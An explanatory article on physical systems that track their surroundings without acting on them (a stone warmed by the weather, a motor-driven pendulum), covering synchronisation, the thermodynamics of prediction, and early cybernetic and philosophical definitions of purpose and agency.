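# One-way driven systems that track their environment without acting on it

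## What is a one-way driven system?

A one-way driven system is a physical system, such as a stone lying in the sun, that is influenced by its surroundings but has little or no influence on them. Physicists study such systems as forced oscillators, and engineers build them as measuring instruments. They also matter in a debate about agency, the capacity that separates things that act from things that events merely happen to. The state of a one-way driven system often comes to match the state of its surroundings. Several proposed tests for goals, internal models or agency are based on this kind of correlation, so a stone may pass them.

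Sun and air warm a stone by day, it cools at night, and its temperature follows the weather with some delay. The weather is the driver, the outside process that forces these changes.

Another example is a pendulum hanging from a pivot that an electric motor slides from side to side. At first the pendulum swings partly at its own natural frequency, but friction damps that motion until only the motion at the motor's frequency remains. The lecture notes *CADS synchronization* derive this result for any damped oscillator under a regular push, however weak.

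The last example is a recording thermometer in a field. Its sensing element expands and contracts with the air temperature and moves a pen across a paper drum. Nobody reads the paper. If a farmer read it and lit heaters in the orchard on cold nights, the air temperature would depend on the pen's position, and the thermometer would no longer be a one-way driven system.

### The equations

Quian Quiroga, Arnhold and Grassberger, in *Learning Driver-Response Relationships from Synchronization Patterns*, write the general form as a pair of equations:

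dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = g(y, x)

Here x is the state of the driver (for the stone, a list of numbers such as air temperature, wind and sunshine) and y is the state of the driven system. The first line gives the driver's rate of change, which depends only on its own present state. The second gives the driven system's rate of change, which depends on both states. The arrangement is one-way because y does not appear in the first line, so x would follow the same course if the stone were painted black, heated in an oven or taken away. Mathematicians call such a driver "autonomous", which means only that its equation contains no outside variable.

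In two-way coupling, the first line becomes dx/dt = f(x, y), so neither system evolves independently. Two pendulum clocks on one wooden beam are coupled this way because each shakes the beam and disturbs the other. *Driving-induced bistability in coupled chaotic attractors* (2013) draws the same contrast between mutual coupling and a "drive-response" scheme, in which the forcing system controls the response.

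A system counts as one-way driven only if x includes everything outside it. A weather vane that opens a greenhouse window has no effect on the wind but does change the greenhouse, so it is one-way only with respect to the wind.

None of this can be inferred from correlation. Two quantities are correlated when certain values of them occur together more often than chance would predict, regardless of whether either one influences the other. *Coupling functions* (2017), a survey of methods for studying interacting systems, distinguishes functional connectivity (statistical dependence, such as correlation) from effective connectivity (the influence that one system exerts on another, under a particular causal model).

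Mutual information is a more general measure of statistical dependence. It is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the air is warm half the time and cold half the time, and the stone is always in the matching condition. Observing the stone then distinguishes between two equally likely states of the air, which is one bit of information. If the stone fails to match one time in ten, whether the air is warm or cold, the mutual information drops to about 0.53 bits. Mutual information is above zero whenever the two variables are not independent, whereas the usual correlation coefficient can miss a nonlinear relation. It is also symmetric, so the air and the stone carry the same amount of information about each other.

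Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that being able to predict one system's state from another's does not in general establish which system drives which. A time lag suggests a direction but does not prove it, because a delay inside one system can make its signal arrive late, and a third system may be driving both.

### One-way influence as an idealisation

No physical object satisfies the one-way equations exactly. Whatever warms the stone loses heat to it, and the pendulum pulls on its pivot. How well the equations describe an object depends on the size of this back-action.

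A thermometer changes the temperature of the thing it measures. Suppose a thermometer at 20 °C, with a heat capacity of 2 J/K, is put into 200 g of water at 80 °C. The water has a heat capacity of about 837 J/K, so it cools by 60 × 2/(2 + 837), or about 0.14 °C, by the time the two reach the same temperature. A cook can ignore that change, but it matters in careful calorimetry. In 2 g of water, the same thermometer would lower the temperature by more than 11 °C. The physics-forum thread *Why Can't a Full-Size Thermometer Measure Thimbleful Hot Water Accurately?* is about this situation, and the answer there is based on the relative heat capacities of the water and the thermometer.

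Whether an object is one-way driven depends on its setting. A one-kilogram stone has a heat capacity of roughly 800 J/K. Outdoors, it has almost no effect on the air temperature, because the wind keeps replacing the air around it. In a sealed box with a cubic metre of air, whose heat capacity is of the same order, the stone and the air would warm and cool each other.

Donetskyi and Shvets (2026), in *Identification of limit sets of a non-ideal system "spherical pendulum-excitation source"*, study a pendulum whose pivot is moved up and down by a motor through a crank. They call the system ideal if the motor has practically unlimited power, so that the pendulum's influence on it can be neglected, and non-ideal if the pendulum consumes power comparable to what the motor supplies. In their simplified equations, which average over the fast rotation, the pendulum affects the motor's speed through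 a single term. Its coefficient is D = −2ml²/(I + 0.5ma²), where m and l are the pendulum's mass and length, a is the length of the crank, and I is the inertia of the motor's rotating parts. As I increases, D approaches zero and the system approaches a one-way system.

Dropping the back-action term can change the kind of behaviour the equations allow. Donetskyi and Shvets report that a pendulum swinging in a plane can move chaotically when its motor has limited power, but not when the power is unlimited. This result is best read as applying to small swings and averaged equations, where a fixed motor speed leaves only two variables, too few for chaos. A pendulum shaken violently by a powerful motor can be chaotic without any back-action. Donetskyi and Shvets also prove that, with strong enough damping, the swing dies out while the pivot keeps moving, whatever the size of the back-action. A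 driver can therefore act on a system without leaving a lasting trace in the variable an observer watches.

One-way equations can fail badly in cell biology. Barton and Sontag (2012), in *The energy costs of biological insulators*, consider a protein that regulates a gene by binding to a site on the DNA. In the ideal one-way version, the concentration Z of free protein depends only on its production k(t) and its decay: dZ/dt = k(t) − δZ. But binding removes molecules from the free pool and release returns them, so the full equation has an additional term for each process. Biologists call this effect of the binding sites on the free protein retroactivity, and Barton and Sontag compare it to output impedance in electrical circuits. When they varied production as a slow sine wave, the amount of bound protein oscillated far less than the one-way equations predicted.

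Cells can come close to the ideal by placing a cycle of chemical reactions between the signal and its target, which shields the signal much as an amplifier shields a source from its load. In Barton and Sontag's simulations, better shielding used more energy, but *High rates of fuel consumption are not required by insulating motifs* (2017) disputes that this is necessary. The later paper also points out that the words "upstream" and "downstream" lose their meaning where retroactivity is strong. The words "driver" and "driven" lose their meaning there too.

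In practice, one can neglect back-action when it changes the driver only slightly compared with the driver's own variation and with the precision the question requires. This has to hold over the whole period of interest, because small effects can add up. It also has to hold for the driver's actual state, since a pebble that does nothing to a stable slope may set off a slide on one that is about to give way.

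### Sensors, effectors and loops

A sensor is a part whose state changes with the surroundings in a way that the rest of the system can use. An effector, called an actuator in engineering, is a part through which the system's internal state changes something outside it. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (2020) finds an asymmetry between the two in free energy (energy available to do work). A sensor starts in a low-energy state, and a change in it raises the system's free energy. An effector starts in a high-energy state and gives up free energy when it changes the world. The recording thermometer has a sensor but no effector. The stone arguably has neither, since no part of it uses the state of another.

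Open-loop control is the reverse of the thermometer's situation. IEEE's *Closed Loop Systems* describes it as applying a predetermined input without observing the result. A garden sprinkler on a timer, for example, waters the lawn at six o'clock even in the rain. A closed-loop controller measures the result, compares it with a desired value and acts to reduce the difference. In a thermostat, the temperature reading switches the heater, which warms the room and so changes the reading. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) describes the same loop in machines with bodies, running from sensors through inference and control to actuators, then to the world and back to the sensors. It treats this loop as a defining property of such agents.

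A control textbook on Caltech's website defines feedback more broadly, as an interaction in which two or more dynamical systems influence each other. By this definition, the thermometer in a thimbleful of water takes part in feedback, because it cools the water and the cooler water lowers its reading. But the thermometer has no desired value and corrects nothing, so two-way influence is a weaker condition than control. It will matter a good deal later which of the two a theory of agency refers to.

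### Tracking, goal pursuit and agency

Tracking is a lasting statistical match between a system's state and the present or past state of its driver. All three running examples track. Tracking differs from goal pursuit, in which a system varies its behaviour to reach or keep some condition despite disturbances. When someone opens a window in winter, a stone on the sill cools along with the room, while the thermostat turns on the heating.

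Formal definitions do not always preserve this difference. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) model an agent and its environment as two coupled machines. An observer picks a "good set" of joint states, such as all those in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some group of states that the joint system never leaves once it enters. If the good set contains every state in which the temperatures of a stone and the surrounding air differ by less than five degrees, and the weather changes slowly enough, the stone qualifies, though it regulates nothing in the ordinary sense. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the good set, which the observer chooses, expresses what should happen, and they do not expect it to be a physical property of the system.

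Agency is harder to define, and no definition is generally accepted. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes two well-known ones. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser add that an agent acts over time, for its own agenda, and so as to affect what it will sense later. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and steer its experience in light of that goal. The stone has a boundary but doesn't seem to meet the other three conditions.

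Most people would agree that the stone is not an agent, and many hesitate to call even the thermostat one. Yet tracking, which the stone does well, is much of what some accounts of agency require. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) requires more than one degree of freedom, an internal structure for acquired information, and some correlation between earlier information and later evolution. On this account, a single electron could count as an agent, provided that it also uses its model in later interactions. A stone whose core still holds yesterday's heat, and whose surface therefore cools more slowly tonight, seems to come at least as close to qualifying.

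Looking inside the system does not straightforwardly help. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into three classes: those without memory, those with memory and fixed rules, and those whose rules change with their own activity. Only systems in the third class could be agents, which rules out the stone. The paper's examples place the classical on/off thermostat in the lowest class, although a nearly identical "bang-bang" thermostat is in the middle one. The middle class also includes the low-pass filter, an electrical circuit that smooths and delays its input much as a stone smooths and delays the weather. By this ordering, the stone may rank above the on/off thermostat, even though the thermostat controls something and the stone does not.

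Another approach is to compare whether a system is simpler to describe by a goal or by a mechanism. *Agents and Devices* (2018) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a falling stone. Saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is parabolic, whereas Newton's laws predict the path. For the thermostat, the goal and the mechanism are about equally simple to state. The stone in the sun seems similar to the falling stone, since a wish to be as warm as the air would not explain why its temperature always lags behind the air's.

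Statistical tests can also miss an agent. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) contrasts living agents with planets, mountains and dead organisms, whose behavior is determined by external forces, then gives the example of a migrating bird that glides on air currents. The wind accounts for most of the bird's motion. The bird occasionally moves a wing slightly to change how it meets the wind, and over a whole migration these movements take it to another continent, but in a record of its flight they are easy to miss among the effects of gusts.

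## Why does a passive object come to mirror its surroundings?

A passive object comes to mirror its surroundings when they keep changing its state and some loss, such as friction or escaping heat, keeps erasing the effects of older changes. Its state then depends mostly on recent outside events.

### The stone in a daily cycle

Let x be the air temperature and y the stone's temperature. According to Newton's law of cooling, the stone gains or loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between them, which gives

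T dy/dt = x − y

Here T is the stone's time constant, its heat capacity divided by the heat that crosses its surface per hour for each degree of difference between the stone and the air. After a sudden change in air temperature, the stone closes about 63% of the gap in time T. For a round stone 20 cm across in a light wind, T is about two hours. The equation assumes that the whole stone has one temperature, which is roughly right at that size. It also leaves out direct sunshine, so it applies to a stone in the shade.

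The solution is

y(t) = y(0) e^(−t/T) + (1/T) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−s/T) x(t − s) ds

The integral is a weighted average of past air temperatures. With T = 2 h, the air temperature two hours ago counts 37% as much as the present one, and the temperature four hours ago counts 14% as much. Bayesian statistics uses the same weights to estimate a slowly wandering quantity from noisy readings. The other term is what remains of the starting temperature. If one stone starts 60 degrees hotter than an identical stone beside it, subtracting their equations eliminates the air temperature, so the gap between them shrinks at the same rate in any weather. After ten hours the gap is 0.4 degrees, and from then on the temperatures of both stones depend almost entirely on past air temperatures.

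If the air temperature follows a sine wave with a period of 24 hours, so that ω = 2π/24 per hour, the stone's temperature settles into a sine wave of the same period. Its swing is 1/√(1 + ω²T²) = 0.89 times the air's, and it lags by arctan(ωT)/ω, or about 1.8 hours. If the air swings 8 degrees either side of its mean, the stone swings about 7.1 degrees. The correlation between the two temperatures at the same moment is the cosine of the phase lag, which for this equation is also 1/√(1 + ω²T²), or 0.89. Shifting the stone's record back by 1.8 hours raises the correlation to 1.

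The stone's temperature follows slow changes in the air temperature much more closely than fast ones. When the air temperature fluctuates with a period of ten minutes, the stone's temperature varies by little more than 1% as much, but it varies almost as much as the air's between summer and winter.

### Random weather

A random driver is a better test of tracking than a sine wave. Any two sine waves of the same period keep a fixed relation to each other even if neither influences the other, which makes tracking look easier than it is.

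A convenient one is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random wandering around a mean in which the correlation between two values s hours apart is e^(−s/τ). Take τ = 6 h, so that the air's correlation with its own past falls to 37% after six hours. Measure both temperatures as deviations from the mean, and let σ² be the variance of the air temperature. The stone's temperature is the weighted average above, so its covariance with the present air temperature is

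cov(x, y) = (σ²/T) ∫₀^∞ e^(−s/T) e^(−s/τ) ds = σ² τ/(τ + T)

The stone's own variance follows from a shortcut. Once that variance is steady, the average of y·dy/dt is zero, so the average of y(x − y) is zero too, and the variance of y equals cov(x, y). The squared correlation is therefore

ρ² = cov(x, y)²/(σ² var(y)) = τ/(τ + T) = 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75

These two quantities have a joint normal distribution, so their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits. Here that is −½ log₂(0.25), or exactly 1 bit. In general it is ½ log₂(1 + τ/T). A pebble with a time constant of half an hour would share 1.85 bits with the same air, and a boulder with a time constant of 18 hours would share only 0.21 bits. A related measure, directed information, also accounts for the direction of influence.

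The stone's temperature correlates most strongly with the air temperature about 73 minutes earlier, where ρ² is 0.89 and the mutual information is 1.58 bits.

The stone's temperature also carries information about the future air temperature and can be used to predict it. The covariance between the stone now and the air three hours from now is e^(−3/6) times the present covariance, so ρ² = 0.75 × e^(−1) = 0.28 and the mutual information is about 0.23 bits. But the present air temperature alone gives 0.33 bits about the air three hours ahead, and adding the stone's temperature gives no more. This is because the stone's temperature reflects only past air temperatures, and the past of an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process is irrelevant to its future once its current value is known.

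With other drivers, the stone's temperature can improve a forecast. In the daily cycle, the air passes through its mean temperature once while warming and once while cooling, and a single reading of the air does not distinguish the two. The stone is about 3.3 degrees below the mean in the first case and 3.3 degrees above it in the second, so someone with a thermometer but no clock could forecast better by touching the stone. The extra information comes from regularities in the weather, which the stone's delay happens to reveal, and the stone's equation is the same in both cases.

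### The pendulum and its starting state

Damping does for the pendulum what heat loss does for the stone. Take two identical pendulums under the same periodic torque, with units in which gravity and the pendulum's length both equal one. As long as the swings stay small, the difference δ between their angles obeys

d²δ/dt² + c dδ/dt + δ = 0

where c is the damping. The torque has dropped out, just as the air temperature did. If c = 0.1 and the torque repeats at the pendulum's natural period, the difference shrinks by about 27% per cycle and is below 1% of its original size after fifteen cycles.

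The pendulum's angle then lags the torque by a quarter of a cycle, so the correlation between the two is zero, even though the torque fully determines the motion. The correlation between the torque and the pendulum's velocity, however, is 1. A search for tracking can therefore fail because it compares the wrong variables.

### Generalised synchronisation

The review *Chaos synchronization* (2024) credits the term "generalised synchronisation" to a 1995 paper by Rulkov and colleagues. Until then, physicists had mostly used "synchronisation" for chaotic systems whose variables become equal. The 1995 paper, *Generalized synchronization of chaos in directionally coupled chaotic systems*, asks only that the state of the driven system become a function of the driver's state:

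y(t) = φ(x(t))

The paper covers only one-way coupling. In the daily cycle, x is the time of day, and φ gives the stone's temperature at that time. In random weather, φ has to depend on the air's whole recent history, because the present air temperature is not enough to determine the stone's temperature.

The function need not be simple or even smooth. Rulkov, Afraimovich and colleagues explain in *Multi-valued mappings in generalized chaos synchronization* that it is smooth when differences in the driven system die out faster than neighbouring trajectories of the driver draw together. Otherwise it can be continuous but too jagged to have a slope. In that case, a small error in measuring the driver may hide much of the relation.

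An experimenter can test for generalised synchronisation without finding φ. In *Generalized synchronization of chaos* (1996), Abarbanel and colleagues proposed using a second, identical copy of the driven system. The experimenter starts the two copies in different states and feeds both the same driving signal. If they converge, the starting state no longer matters. The two stones from the oven example pass this test, as do the two gently forced pendulums.

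Two copies of the driven system can converge even when the driver is chaotic. *Synchronization of Chaos* (2017) gives an example in which the driver is the Lorenz system, a standard set of three chaotic equations, and the copies come to coincide once the coupling strength exceeds about 0.2. The conditional Lyapunov exponents are the average exponential rates at which small differences between the copies grow under the shared signal. If all of these exponents are negative, nearby copies converge, however irregular the signal.

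Engineers use the same property in reservoir computing, a machine-learning technique that feeds a signal into a fixed network and trains only the layer that reads the network's state. Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, give a common rule for updating that state. At each step the new state is (1 − α) times the old state plus α times a squashed mixture of the old state and the new input. Without the squashing and the mixing, the rule becomes

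y[i+1] = (1 − α) y[i] + α x[i+1]

which is the cooling law in discrete steps. For a stone with T = 2 h and readings every six minutes, α is about 0.05. Mathematically, the stone is a reservoir with a single node. The person who trains the readout supplies the purpose, and nobody has trained one for the stone.

Two copies of a system can converge even when the driver alone does not determine their state. *Ensemble Reservoir Computing for Physical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a system whose state is u cos t + e^(−t)x₀, where u is the current input and x₀ the starting value. Two copies with different starting values converge because the second term decays to zero. But the same input history produces different states at different times, because the state also depends directly on t through cos t.

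### When the pendulum stops tracking

Harder forcing can destroy the agreement between copies. *Computational Physics* (2015) describes two pendulums with slightly different starting positions. Under weak forcing, the difference between them shrinks exponentially. As the force increases, the difference shrinks more slowly, and chaos begins when it grows exponentially instead. *A computer controlled pendulum with position readout* (2009) shows the same progression in a laboratory apparatus, from nearly harmonic motion to motion that never becomes periodic, even though the force is.

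*Lyapunov exponents in constrained and unconstrained ordinary differential equations* (Hartl, 2003) works through a case with c = 0.1 and a torque of 2.5 sin t, which peaks at two and a half times the greatest torque gravity can exert. The largest Lyapunov exponent is 0.160, so a small difference between copies grows by a factor of e^(0.160 × 2π), or about 2.7, in each cycle of the torque. A difference of a millionth of a radian would grow to a radian in about fourteen cycles.

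Damping has not stopped working in this case. The equation for a small difference is now

d²δ/dt² + c dδ/dt + cos(θ) δ = 0

where θ is the pendulum's angle from hanging straight down. Near the bottom, cos θ is close to 1 and gravity pulls both copies towards the same place. Above the horizontal, cos θ is negative and gravity pulls them apart, as it does two pencils balanced on their points and leaning slightly different ways. Hartl's other exponent is −0.262, and the two add up to about −0.1, the negative of the damping. A small cloud of starting states therefore still shrinks in area while stretching into a longer and longer thread.

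After that, the motor's history no longer determines the pendulum's position, and one pendulum's position can't be used to predict that of another on an identical motor. The pendulum's position may still depend statistically on the motor, since certain positions may be more likely at one point of the motor's cycle than at another. But the pendulum no longer tracks the motor in the sense of generalised synchronisation, because its present state now depends partly on tiny details of its past that damping would otherwise have removed.

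Some systems fall between full convergence and chaos. According to *Dissipative Nonlinear Dynamics in Holography* (2013), a pendulum driven with increasing force goes through period doubling before it becomes chaotic. After the first doubling, its motion repeats once every two cycles of the force. Two copies of the pendulum can then settle into the same motion one cycle apart and never match, even though each stays synchronized with the force.

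Rulkov and colleagues found a similar case in simulations of two electronic circuits, in which the driver ran about twice as fast as the driven circuit. With coupling above 2.1, copies of the driven circuit converged. Around 2.0 they separated in sporadic bursts. Between about 1.5 and 1.9 each copy followed the driver again, but in one of two phases, depending on how it had started. The function φ then has two values, and the driven circuit permanently retains one bit of information about its initial state. Rounding errors can make two identical copies merge on a computer even when their agreement is unstable, so Rulkov and colleagues made the coupling of one copy slightly stronger.

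*The effects of time-dependent dissipation on the basins of attraction* (2014) examines how damping affects which lasting motions are possible for a pendulum whose pivot moves up and down, and how many starting states lead to each. In *Multiple Transitions to Chaos in a Damped Parametrically Forced Pendulum*, Kim and Lee found that the hanging position repeatedly loses and regains stability as the shaking grows, with repeated transitions to chaos rather than a single threshold. Being passive therefore does not guarantee that a driven system will track its surroundings. It also has to lose the differences left by its own past.

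### The thermodynamics of prediction

Tracking also takes energy, and physicists have related the amount to prediction. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) describes a system in contact with a heat bath at constant temperature, while a randomly changing driver does work on it. The system has no influence on the driver. One example is a microscopic bead in water, held in a laser trap whose centre moves at random. The bead lags behind the trap as the stone lags behind the air, and water molecules also jostle it. The theory does not cover the stone, because the stone's driver is the temperature of its surroundings, which the theory holds fixed.

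Time runs in alternating steps. In a work step, the driver changes from x_t to x_(t+1) while the system stays in state s_t, and the system's energy changes because the trap has moved. In a relaxation step, the driver stays put while the system moves and exchanges heat with the bath. Still and colleagues define two quantities:

I_mem(t) = I[s_t; x_t]

I_pred(t) = I[s_t; x_(t+1)]

The first, the memory, is the mutual information between the system's state and the driver's present value. The second, the predictive power, is the mutual information between the same state and the driver's next value. Their difference is information about the driver that does not help to predict it, which the paper calls "nostalgia". The central result is that, for each work step,

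⟨W_diss⟩/(k_B T_bath) = I_mem(t) − I_pred(t)

Here ⟨W_diss⟩ is the average dissipated work, the part of the driver's work that nobody could recover from the system even in principle. T_bath is the bath's temperature, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Information is in nats, the natural-logarithm unit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The proof starts from the definition of recoverable energy, or nonequilibrium free energy, as the average energy minus k_B T_bath times the uncertainty about the system's state given the driver's value. The system does not move during a work step, so the work done equals the change in average energy. Subtracting the change in free energy from the work cancels the energy terms and leaves k_B T_bath times the rise in uncertainty, from H[s_t | x_t] to H[s_t | x_(t+1)]. This rise equals the mutual information lost when the driver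 changes.

For example, if a driver has two equally likely states and a system matches it 90% of the time, as in the earlier example of warm and cold air, the memory is 0.53 bits. If the driver has a 10% chance of switching before the next step, independently of the system, the system's current state matches the driver's next state 82% of the time, so the predictive power is 0.32 bits. The other 0.21 bits are nostalgia, which corresponds to about 6 × 10⁻²² joules of dissipated work per step at room temperature (300 K).

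Over a whole run, the equality becomes a lower bound, because the system can also dissipate energy as it relaxes. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, calculated the share of total dissipation due to nostalgia in models with two system states and two driver states. In the limit of short time steps, the share was at least 1/(1 + κ/k), where κ is the rate at which the driver switches and k is the rate at which the system responds. Nostalgia therefore accounts for at least 75% of the dissipation when the system responds three times as fast as the driver switches.

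Nostalgia can account for a far smaller share of the dissipation when the object has a continuous range of positions. Suppose the trap's centre follows an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process whose memory is three times the bead's time constant, the same ratio as for the air and the stone. Nostalgia then accounts for about 75% of the dissipation if the trap moves much less than the bead jitters, but only about 4% if the variance of the trap's position is a hundred times that of the jitter. An ordinary pendulum's swing is vastly larger than its thermal jitter, so the bound from nostalgia is far below the heat that friction produces.

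In a steady state, the system loses as much information when the driver moves as it regains when it relaxes. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) calls this regain the "learning rate". The bead "learns" only in the sense that the trap pulls it towards a new position.

None of this requires a goal. The proof uses an energy function, a heat bath and probabilities, and it applies equally to a biological motor and an unobserved bead. Still and colleagues call the model "implicit", which fits because it consists of the statistical relation between the system's state and the driver's next value. The theorem also does not imply that physical systems tend to become good predictors. A bead that the trap does not affect has no memory, no predictive power and no dissipation. Energy efficiency favours prediction only when something already requires the system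 to keep a memory of its driver. Natural selection may impose that requirement on a molecular machine, but nothing imposes it on a stray bead or a pendulum.

The result also applies only to the driver's next value. *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013) studied receptor molecules under a periodic signal and found that very fast receptors predicted the near future best. For a prediction three-eighths of a cycle ahead, the best receptors responded at about the signal's own frequency, where dissipation can be greatest. So the best predictor is not always the most efficient, even in a one-way system. The same is true of some systems that act on their surroundings. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (2025) proves that in some environments an agent that extracts work as efficiently as possible must lose information about its own past actions, and so cannot predict its next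 observation as well as possible.

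## How did early definitions of purpose deal with passive objects?

Early definitions of purpose often relied on correlation, so they needed another way to exclude objects that merely track. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, which they described as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this condition when it reaches the ship, but by that phrase alone a stone left in the shade would also qualify, because it ends up at the temperature of the air.

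The physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow wanted to describe animals and machines in the same terms. They looked at how an object's output relates to its input and ignored its internal structure. Any change in an object that an outsider can detect counts as behaviour, including the warming of a stone. They then narrowed this broad class by four divisions, each of which applies only to the class on the left of the row above.

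| What divides the cases | Class that the next row divides further | Remaining class |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the output energy | Active: the object supplies it | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Direction to a goal | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Signals from the goal during the behaviour | With feedback: an amoeba following a source | Without feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
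| Extrapolation of the goal's path | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: the amoeba |

They further ranked predictive behaviour by the number of paths to be anticipated. The cat anticipates only the mouse's path, while someone who throws a stone at a moving target must anticipate the paths of both the stone and the target.

### Where the stone and the clock drop out

The division by energy source excludes most passive objects before the question of purpose comes up. The stone gets all the energy that warms it from the sun and air, and the pendulum gets all the energy that keeps it swinging from the motor.

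A clock passes this step because its wound spring powers its hands. Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded it at the next step because its movement has no specific final condition. The hands do keep a definite correlation with the Earth's rotation for as long as the spring lasts, so the clock fails only because that correlation is not a final condition. A gun fails because someone can fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it works.

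The energy division is less reliable in the evening because active objects may use energy they stored earlier, provided that the present input does not power the output directly. After sunset, the stone gives off heat it absorbed during the day. With the time constant and daily cycle assumed earlier, a stone 20 cm across gives off nearly 5 watts when it is furthest above the air temperature. This is active behaviour under the definition as written, and in steady air it leads to a final condition in which the stone and the air are at the same temperature.

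The feedback requirement does not clearly exclude the stone cooling in the evening either. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, in which an object's distance from its goal controls what it does. (A snake's strike is too fast to correct, so the snake gets its signals beforehand.) The difference between the stone's temperature and the air's likewise controls how fast the stone's temperature changes. The temperature difference also moves the heat, whereas the sound or light from a ship only steers the torpedo, and a separate energy supply drives its propeller. The 1943 definition does not state that the energy must come from a separate supply.

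The energy division also excludes too much. Only active behaviour can be purposeful, and a soaring bird's flight counts as passive because the bird controls energy that stays outside it. The migrating bird described earlier, which crosses a continent with a few slight wing movements, would have no purpose while it glides.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purposeful behaviour was vague and "operationally largely meaningless". They kept the concept because of voluntary action, arguing that a person who decides to drink from a glass chooses that purpose, not which muscles to contract.

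### The exchange with Taylor

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised the definition almost term by term. He noted that a perfectly static object surrounded by moving ones would exhibit "behaviour", since it changes with respect to its surroundings. He was right, but this does little to weaken the definition. Rosenblueth and colleagues had already said that "behaviour" was too broad without further divisions, and a boulder in a river supplies no energy to what happens around it.

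Taylor's point about correlation is more serious. The 1943 paper uses the word only once and never defines it. Taylor wrote that in ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and in a stricter use, if one constantly accompanies the other, as the hands of a clock do. He thought the looser sense was intended. Neither sense separates pursuit from tracking. In the looser sense, every object is correlated with everything near it, and in the stricter sense, the stone and the air qualify along with the clock hands. A better measure of correlation would not have helped, because the one bit of information that the stone shares with the air is well defined and is the same whether or not anything has a goal.

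Taylor also argued that it is hard to identify the goal of an inanimate process without unknowingly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship has also reached a definite distance from the seabed and a definite battery charge. Someone who calls the hit its goal may be relying on what the navy wanted.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950), complaining that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road, trying to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls steered the car instead of a human driver.

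The example of a car pursuing a man is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an observer must know about a mind inside the car before recognising pursuit. But it works because the reader imagines the man dodging and the car turning after him. A sledge on a rope also follows the man who pulls it, and keeps its distance more exactly than the car would. The two behave differently when something gets in the way, since the sledge catches on a tree that a competent driver would steer around. The 1943 definition mentions only a single final condition, which cannot capture this difference.

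In a rejoinder, Taylor supplied the account of purpose that his critics had accused him of withholding. He held that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something in the future and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. Either may be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also pointed out that the cybernetic view was not new. Perry had reviewed a nearly identical one in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry's own provisional definition made purpose depend on whether an action agrees with the agent's expectation.

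Requiring beliefs and desires excludes the stone, but it also excludes the torpedo and much of biology. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) recounts the philosopher Ernest Nagel's objection that a tadpole's growth into a frog is directed to an end, although nothing in the tadpole resembles a belief or a desire. Tacit beliefs raise a further difficulty because, if behaviour is the evidence for them, someone still has to say which behaviour counts, which was the original problem. Taylor's points about correlation and the choice of goal therefore hold up better than his own replacement definition.

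### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

In *Analytical Biology*, Sommerhoff (1950) defined purpose over a range of possible cases instead of by a single end state. His definition, which he called directive correlation, relates an earlier event C, a state of the surroundings E, a simultaneous response R, and a later outcome G.

Take a penalty kick in football. C is the angle at which the kicker strikes the ball, E is the place where the ball reaches the goal line, R is the position of the goalkeeper's hands at that moment, and G is a save. Write e(c) and r(c) for the values of E and R that follow when C has the value c. The response is directively correlated with the surroundings, with respect to G, if three conditions hold:

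1. Changing c within some range changes both e(c) and r(c).
2. Every matching pair, e(c) with r(c), leads to G.
3. Mismatched pairs from the same range do not lead to G.

Suppose the ball can go left, centre or right, and so can the goalkeeper. Three of the nine combinations produce a save. A goalkeeper who reads the kick achieves one of those three wherever the ball goes. One who always dives left will sometimes make a save, but fails the first condition because r(c) never changes. The definition therefore depends on what would have happened after other kicks, so a single save is not enough to show that a goalkeeper meets it. It does not require feedback, since the goalkeeper need not correct the dive once it has begun, and so the striking snake can satisfy it too. The psychiatrist and cyberneticist Ross Ashby restated Sommerhoff's idea in set theory in his notebooks of 1958 and 1959, which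 the index page *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* lists.

For the stone, C is whether the clouds clear at noon, E is the air temperature at three o'clock, and R is the stone's temperature at three o'clock. Clearing skies raise both temperatures, so the first condition holds. But the match between the two temperatures ordinarily doesn't bring about any further outcome G, and the other two conditions can't be applied without one.

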